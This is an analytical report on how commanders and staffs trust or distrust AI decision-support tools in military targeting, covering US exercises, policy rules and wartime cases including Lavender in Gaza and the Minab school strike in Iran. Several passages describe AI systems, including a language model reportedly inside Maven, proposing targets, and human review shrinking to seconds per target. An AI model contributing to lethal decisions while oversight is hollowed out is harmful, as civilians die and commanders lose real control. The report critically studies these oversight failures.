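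After DASH 1, Henley cited "anecdotal evidence" that the tools made people more confident in their decisions. At DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reported that this also made battle managers more confident. As with the explanations in the Israeli targeting study, the benefit depends on whether people also got better at rejecting wrong recommendations, and nobody has published figures on that.

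The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data at DASH 2. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint, after which the lead researcher said a well-designed team of people and machines "can effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". The announcements give no workload scores and do not report that anyone asked operators how much control they felt. Operators could use the freed attention to check the advice or to handle more tasks. The officer at MASH whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one used to take had apparently used it for more tasks.

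The MASH participants were also unusually alert users. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, says their job was to test the AI's logic and report its limitations to developers sitting behind them. Someone using the same tool alone on a night shift may check less carefully for mistakes, so automation bias could be worse in a headquarters than in the experiment.

Errors can also build up when tools are joined together. At MASH, one tool proposed actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built a plan around each match. If each had a 90% chance of getting its part right, and mistakes were independent, only about 73% of the finished plans would be free of error (0.9³). Companies could also swap their tools in and out behind a common screen that looked the same to the operator whichever company's software was running. This makes the system easier to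 use, but operators can't learn to distrust the weakest tool unless the screen identifies it. In July 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that his team was still analysing the data (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

The officers running the series insist that a person will always make the final decision. But in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes two roles for that person. A human *in* the loop helps to create the decision. A human *on* the loop has the same authority but less control, because the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, leaving the person to "just make some final decisions".

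### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has been testing software for longer. Its Scarlet Dragon series began in 2020 as a table-top exercise and now takes place three times a year. Soldiers practise finding targets, confirming that they are lawful, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing at them, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds at practice targets. In a recent exercise, according to the U.S. Department of War, a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through the Maven Smart System while loading its launcher onto a transport plane.

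Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about 20 people, whereas the older cell had more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but Probasco compares staff numbers.

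Much of the saving probably came from work that needed little judgement. Probasco explains that without Maven, staff collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand, and each step can introduce errors. When software replaces a clerk who copies coordinates from one program to another, no judgement is lost, and the coordinates may well be more accurate.

Still, the figure measures output per person, not judgement. Two cells that each process 100 targets in a day can look equally productive even if one wrongly approves two and the other ten. Smaller cells also have fewer people who might notice a mistake. If one checker misses 20% of errors, adding a second who is equally careful and works independently would cut the share missed to 4%. To compare the cells' judgement, the Army would have to publish how many wrong targets each approved, how many correct ones it rejected, and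 how often someone overruled a recommendation. The exercises could supply these numbers, because the organisers know what the practice targets are.

Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people did all this work, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to review it, they would have an average of 24 seconds each. That may be enough to dismiss what is clearly a lorry, but it seems too little to decide whether a building full of people is a lawful target, unless the staff did most of the thinking beforehand.

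Probasco also gives an encouraging example of calibrated trust. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this partly because the corps developed the software in 90-day cycles with regular exercises, so the same people repeatedly saw how it behaved. A unit that receives the finished product just before it deploys will have had less chance to learn when the software performs poorly.

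### Teaching officers to question AI

Defence officials often treat training as the answer to misplaced trust. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new training, doctrine and permissions to make its people comfortable with AI agents. But comfort can be a poor goal, because a good course should also make officers less comfortable with bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues describe a West Point curriculum in which all cadets, including those studying English or politics, learn to work with AI responsibly and think critically about it. They call the goal "justified confidence". The academy chose "The Human and the Machine" as its theme for the 2024–25 academic year.

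The aircraft experiment included no untrained cadets, so it can't show whether this teaching works. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), 88% of the cadets saw strong benefits in AI, compared with 73% of the public, and about twice as many cadets as civilians worried about dangerous consequences. Horowitz told the magazine that the results suggest training could work, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

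West Point could test its AI lessons at little expense. Every cadet takes the international relations course from which the researchers recruited, so half the classes could take the aircraft test before their AI lessons and half afterwards. The academy would need roughly 350 cadets, fewer than the 529 the researchers invited, for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 18% to 8% in the share of wrong advice that cadets follow. A drop of that size would be about as large as the gap between the civilians and the cadets.

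Watching a system fail may help trainees more than a lecture on automation bias, since it seemed to protect people in the simulated nuclear crises. Trainees should see missed threats as well as false alarms. They should also see cases in which the machine was right and the crew wrong, because a course that taught only suspicion would make crews more likely to reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

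### Advice for commanders

CSET recommends five measures to commanders whose units use decision support. Each addresses a different way in which reliance can go wrong:

| Measure | Error it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for when and where staff may use the system | Carrying trust from a familiar setting into a new one | Staff may use a tank detector in open country but need a second source in a city. |
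| Train operators, and examine those involved in lethal operations | Automation bias and algorithm aversion | A candidate must reject some wrong recommendations and accept some surprising but correct ones. |
| Recertify units regularly | Trust that stays the same while the software, the enemy or the staff change | A unit repeats its tests after a software update. |
| Appoint a responsible AI officer | Pressure within the organisation to hurry or keep quiet | The officer reports a fault to a higher authority although the staff wants to go on using the system. |
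| Record incidents and harms | Selective memory, and repeated mistakes | A log shows that most false alarms came from one type of sensor. |

The first measure is probably the most useful in a crisis, because a commander can set the criteria beforehand. An officer who has to decide during the crisis whether the software still works in fog will be tempted to say yes. CSET also wants commanders to prepare their forces to change the software's settings as the situation and their tolerance for risk change. A threshold that suits the search for an enemy launcher in war might produce far too many alarms in a tense peace.

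CSET models the responsible AI officer and the incident records on the armed forces' existing programmes for safety and accidents. The comparison is good, but a bad recommendation, unlike a crash, may leave no trace. If a commander rejects correct advice and nothing terrible happens, nobody will file a report. Five recorded errors are also a much higher error rate in 100 recommendations than in 10,000. Units should therefore also log a random sample of ordinary recommendations, recording what the officer thought beforehand, what the software advised and what turned out to be true. This sample would also reveal selective trust.

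None of the five measures directly addresses an illusion of control over the enemy. A perfectly trained unit with certified software can still misjudge how a rival government will react to a strike.

### American rules on human judgement

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. As the U.S. Department of War summarises it, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions. The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate, and it mostly doesn't cover decision support software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

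The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording may need to check for a newer version.

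Congress is considering its own rule, a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly added it to the annual defence bill, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Having that authority doesn't guarantee humans actual control. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

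### International rules and nuclear weapons

Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative from 2023, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand the systems well enough to make sound judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers decision support as well as weapons, and includes both the analyst who receives a recommendation and the commander who approves it. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. It isn't legally binding, and the training clause doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice.

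A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 draft, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, would have states take measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The group was due to report to a review conference in 2026, so the wording may have changed. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so they mostly don't cover systems that produce target lists for an officer to approve.

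Governments' clearest statements on human control concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty or provides a way to verify compliance.

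The American wording is stronger because it includes the word "informing". If the promise covered only the final decision, software could detect the missiles, estimate the chance of an attack and write the recommendation, as long as a president gave the order. Because it also covers the information behind that decision, it requires a human at the earlier steps, where Petrov was in 1983. But it doesn't specify what that human must do, so a warning officer who had two minutes and passed on the software's estimate unchanged would still count as a human in the loop.

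## Accounts from wars: how commanders and staffs have used these systems

Evidence from wars shows how officers use the software when trusting it too much or too little can kill people, which exercises cannot show. But it is much harder to interpret than evidence from exercises, because it consists of accident inquiries, anonymous interviews, official denials and news reports, some of which contradict one another.

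### An airliner and two friendly jets

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

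The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had tracked the plane correctly. Aegis recordings show the plane climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up, and one reported a military code, probably because the equipment was still picking up signals from the airport. The captain relied on these reports.

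The Navy's findings on the Vincennes fit confirmation bias better than algorithm aversion, which is how Kahn and colleagues classify the case. The crew expected an attack and misread the numbers. They don't seem to have read the data correctly and then overruled it. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, and a plain message that the aircraft was climbing might have saved it. The case is therefore one of the best historical arguments for software that corrects human bias, provided that the correction reaches the person making the decision.

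On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had no working link to the wider air picture. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed a missile was heading for them. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

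The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken even one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

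With a minute left to decide and no second source of information, many careful people would have fired on the Tornado, so it is hard to blame the battery crew's decision on gullibility. The excessive trust in the system came mostly from training and procedures that the Army had chosen long before the engagement.

A general instruction to trust software more would have helped on the Vincennes but made an accident in the Patriot batteries more likely, and an instruction to trust it less would have had the opposite effect. Neither system used modern machine learning, but the crews in both cases had legal authority to fire, very little time and a strong expectation of attack.

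### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known accounts of officers using AI to choose targets come from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported most of them. According to these accounts, a system called Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while another called Lavender looks for people. Abraham's report on Lavender relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender reportedly scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

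One officer told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man. Abraham's sources also said that the army had examined a sample of Lavender's results, found them about 90% accurate, and then approved wide use of its lists.

If that error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 wrongly. Checking a target's sex would do little about this, because it only catches mistakes where the target is a woman. An officer who did the check perfectly would still approve every man wrongly marked as a fighter.

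The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Its written procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. Legal advisers and senior officers must then review the target before a commander decides. These procedures don't show whether staff followed them in a week with thousands of strikes.

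Later reporting also disputes the 20-second account. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

This moves the most important decision from the officer at the screen to whoever set the cut-off score. In an invented example, a cut-off of 90 produces 5,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, and a cut-off of 70 produces 30,000, of which 15% are wrong. A commander who lowered the cut-off from 90 to 70 would raise the number of people wrongly listed from 250 to 4,500 without changing the software. Analysts could then spend ten minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds and still miss many of these mistakes if they had little information beyond what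 the software had used.

Both versions may be true. Twenty seconds could be the time one officer spent on a step in a longer process, or the practice of one unit in the first weeks of the war. Outsiders can't tell, because the Israeli military hasn't published records of how long its staff spent on each target or how many they rejected.

### "The machine did it coldly"

One of Abraham's sources stated unusually directly the belief that software is less biased than people. The officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

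The officer had a point, because Lavender had no emotions and a grieving analyst might well have seen fighters everywhere. But the system's output could still be biased, because people chose the data that went into the scores, decided which behaviour counted as suspicious, and set the cut-off. They also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the limit was 15 or 20 for a strike on a junior fighter. If anger influenced those choices, the software applied the results to every name on the list.

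"Easier" may mean either that the officer thought the decisions were better or that they were less painful to make. Someone who feels relieved of a burden has a reason not to look for mistakes, because finding one would bring the burden back.

The officer who described the 20-second checks reported having "zero added value as a human" beyond being a stamp of approval. This officer felt they had very little control and, if the account is accurate, they were right. An illusion of control is more likely to have arisen higher up, among commanders who saw that a human had approved every target and assumed that the human had judged each one.

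These accounts come from a few anonymous people out of the thousands who took part. They show that some officers saw the software as more objective than their colleagues, but not how many did or whether this belief changed what they approved.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Those killed included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

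A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers can spend longer than that judging each one because many teams work at once and much of the judging is done earlier. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials explain that the United States has compiled lists of fixed targets over decades, with military lawyers reviewing them. Staff then review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. For such targets, the software may mainly help plan many attacks quickly, rather than decide what to attack.

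"Supported" can also mean many things. Maven can suggest targets, rank them, propose munitions and calculate the fuel a mission needs. It also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, and considers language models a long way from making targeting decisions. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Because these accounts disagree about the model's basic task, nobody outside the military can say how much it influenced commanders.

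Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Yet in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

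Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the theory failed. If he is right, real control over their own forces may have given them an illusion of control over the enemy. This interpretation is plausible, but nobody has published a measure of how much control American commanders thought they had. Americans also expected too much from bombing in Vietnam, long before AI could have affected their judgment.

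### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base on one site, but pictures from 2016 show a fence separating them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

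Press reports offer three explanations, which differ in what they imply about the software:

| Explanation | What went wrong | What it implies about decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | The target list still described the building as military. | Software passed on an old human error, and may have helped people act on it faster. |
| Missed or ignored warnings | Information that the site had changed didn't stop the strike. | Better connected databases might have saved the school. |
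| Over-reliance on AI | Staff checked less because they trusted the system. | The software itself weakened human judgement. |

The evidence for outdated intelligence is the most detailed. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target list, who had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, and public information about the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can compare far more pictures and documents than a human team.

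That may be true, but the procedure that Albergotti describes limited how much AI could help. Reviewers had computer vision software that compares old and new pictures, but they normally sent it a target only after noticing something odd, so they had no reason to use it if nothing looked wrong. It is unknown whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab. A system that automatically compared pictures of every target before a strike would work better, because it wouldn't depend on a reviewer having doubts first.

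The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst had also left a warning, a 2019 note recording changes at the site. Nobody planning the strike saw the note, because the military's systems weren't connected. This is a different failure from reading a warning and rejecting it, although headline writers call both "ignored". Decision support is supposed to solve this kind of problem, but a commander may believe that a fused picture contains everything the military knows when it lacks a crucial note from an unconnected database.

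Over-reliance on AI has the weakest public evidence. O'Connor includes it among the causes that media reports attribute to American officials, but no published document shows what the reviewers saw on their screens or how they used it. If staff did over-rely on AI, they probably made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the target was sound. To establish this, investigators would have to find out whether the same people would have looked at newer pictures without Maven.

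The explanations can all be true at once. An old entry can stay on the list while the note correcting it is stored elsewhere, and a staff with hundreds of strikes to prepare can assume that someone or something has already checked. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. Lewis added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

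Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). This is consistent with the public evidence, but Palantir has an obvious interest in avoiding blame. Software that works exactly as designed can also contribute to a mistake, for instance by displaying a ten-year-old label as clearly as one from yesterday.

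### An inquiry without a published result

The official findings would settle much of this, but the Pentagon hadn't released them by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, the defence secretary's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN) reports that an independent investigation began that month and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

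American officials have admitted a little more over time. In May, Cooper told a House committee that the Minab attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

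A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It concluded that the US had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military target. The US government didn't answer the mission's requests for information or meetings.

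The duty to verify applies whatever software a headquarters uses. A commander therefore can't meet it just by showing that Maven listed the site as military. Critics can also argue that the checks were inadequate without proving that AI caused the error.

### Sound approvals and a more destructive war

Minab was a mistake about a single target, but Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany worry about what happens when targets are identified correctly. The laws of war never oblige an army to strike every lawful target, and much of the restraint in past wars came from armies making fewer attacks than the law allowed.

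Shereshevsky and Shany attribute that restraint to moral and practical considerations and the limits of technology. A commander might leave a barracks untouched out of mercy, to save the missile for something more useful, or because they don't know the barracks exists. Decision support removes much of that ignorance. It could also weaken moral restraint if other officers find, as Abraham's source did, that a machine's coldness makes killing easier.

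Suppose every strike in a war is lawful and, on average, one civilian dies for every two strikes. A staff that can find and approve 200 targets will kill about 100 civilians. With software that finds 4,000 equally lawful targets, the same standards lead to about 2,000 deaths. Each commander may have read each file carefully and had full control over each approval. But the total resulted from the speed of the process, without anyone deciding that the war was worth 2,000 civilian lives.

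A commander can therefore gain control over individual decisions while losing control over the war. Commanders' sense of control is likely to depend on the individual decisions, because they make those every day but see the total only in a monthly report.

The argument has at least two weak points. First, a longer list also gives commanders more choice, so they could strike only the 200 targets with the lowest risk to civilians. Second, a government that wants great destruction may achieve it without AI. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether bitter urban wars would be much less destructive if armies lacked these systems.

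Cooper's target list in Iran ran out, which shows that software doesn't create an endless supply of targets. But if an air campaign slows down only when its list runs out, the supply of targets limited the war, not a decision that it had gone far enough. The public reports don't show whether American commanders chose to leave many known targets alone.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest presuming that a strike planned with decision support is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another option is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Lawyers would have to define "high-value", and an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. Neither rule would cap total harm if the number of strikes kept growing, so a commander would also need to review the running total and decide whether to continue.

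### Why these accounts can't isolate the effect of AI

A 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha shows how hard it is to separate the software's role from other factors. As American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. Shabibi (2026) recounts the strike in *Maven's dawn* and notes that the military rejected the survivor's claim.

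The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it didn't identify who was inside or order the attack. Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, and the men would probably have driven home. Whether this counts as a failure of AI, of the commander or of the rules for the raid depends on what the commander saw and believed, which isn't in the public record. Maven's role only became public this year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

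Secrecy of this kind affects nearly every case. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven remains classified. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed reports from Gaza, Ukraine and the American programme. They caution that it is difficult to identify what a system did in a particular use of force without privileged access.

The people who do talk have motives to slant their accounts. An officer may blame the machine to ease their conscience, a company may blame the officers to protect its product, and a government may blame old data because that sounds less reckless than having rushed. Iran's ambassador to the UN has cited AI's role to support his government's case that the war is illegal. Their statements may still be true, but agreement between people with opposing interests is stronger evidence than any single account.

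Rules and emotions change at the same time as the software. In Gaza, Israel expanded its use of AI just after the deadliest attack in its history, when its commanders were also reportedly accepting many more civilian deaths per strike. If those commanders approved more strikes than in earlier wars, AI, anger and the looser rules could each be responsible, and an army without AI would also have killed many people under the same rules.

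There is no comparison group. Shabibi examined Somalia, where the United States introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, but the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country earlier that year, so comparing the years before and after can't show that Maven caused the rise or rule out that it prevented some deaths. The finding still counts against claims that the record already proves the system makes war more humane.

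Armed forces could make much better use of information they already hold by comparing targets that software proposed with targets that analysts proposed in the same month and under the same rules, then checking how many of each were wrong. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because an army can't otherwise tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

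### Aversion in experiments, approval in war

In the experiment with a replica targeting system, Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts, but Abraham's sources described colleagues who approved the machine's targets almost automatically. Both groups came from the same armed forces, so national culture can't easily explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that people had different human alternatives in mind. Participants in an experiment compare software with an analyst they have never met and presumably imagine as competent, whereas the officer who praised the machine's coldness was comparing it with exhausted, grieving colleagues. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the analyst had lost a friend two days earlier.

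Orders may matter more than an officer's own trust in the software. A participant in an experiment can refuse a strike without consequences. In Gaza, according to Abraham, the army had already approved the use of Lavender's lists, and superiors pressed for more targets. An officer could distrust the software and still pass on its recommendations, which would look like automation bias to an observer even though the officer's judgement wasn't biased. The Patriot crews were in a similar position, because they had learned in training how much to trust the system.

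In war, commanders may also have already made decisions that the experiment left to each participant. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow software when a strike threatened many civilians. If a commander has already set a limit of 15 civilian deaths, an officer who sees an estimate of 12 may assume the decision has already been made.

The experiments also cover a different kind of mistake from the one at Minab, because they test how people respond to a machine's recommendation. The school was apparently on a list that humans had compiled, and the danger was that nobody would question it. People who are wary of a new software recommendation may be much less wary of an old entry that looks like an established fact.

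The Israeli experiment suggests that officers are naturally reluctant to follow software. If so, when officers approve targets hastily in a war, the cause is probably orders, pace and permissive rules more than uncritical trust in the software. Teaching officers about automation bias would then do little good on its own. A headquarters would also have to limit how many targets each officer approves in a shift and let officers reject targets without penalty.
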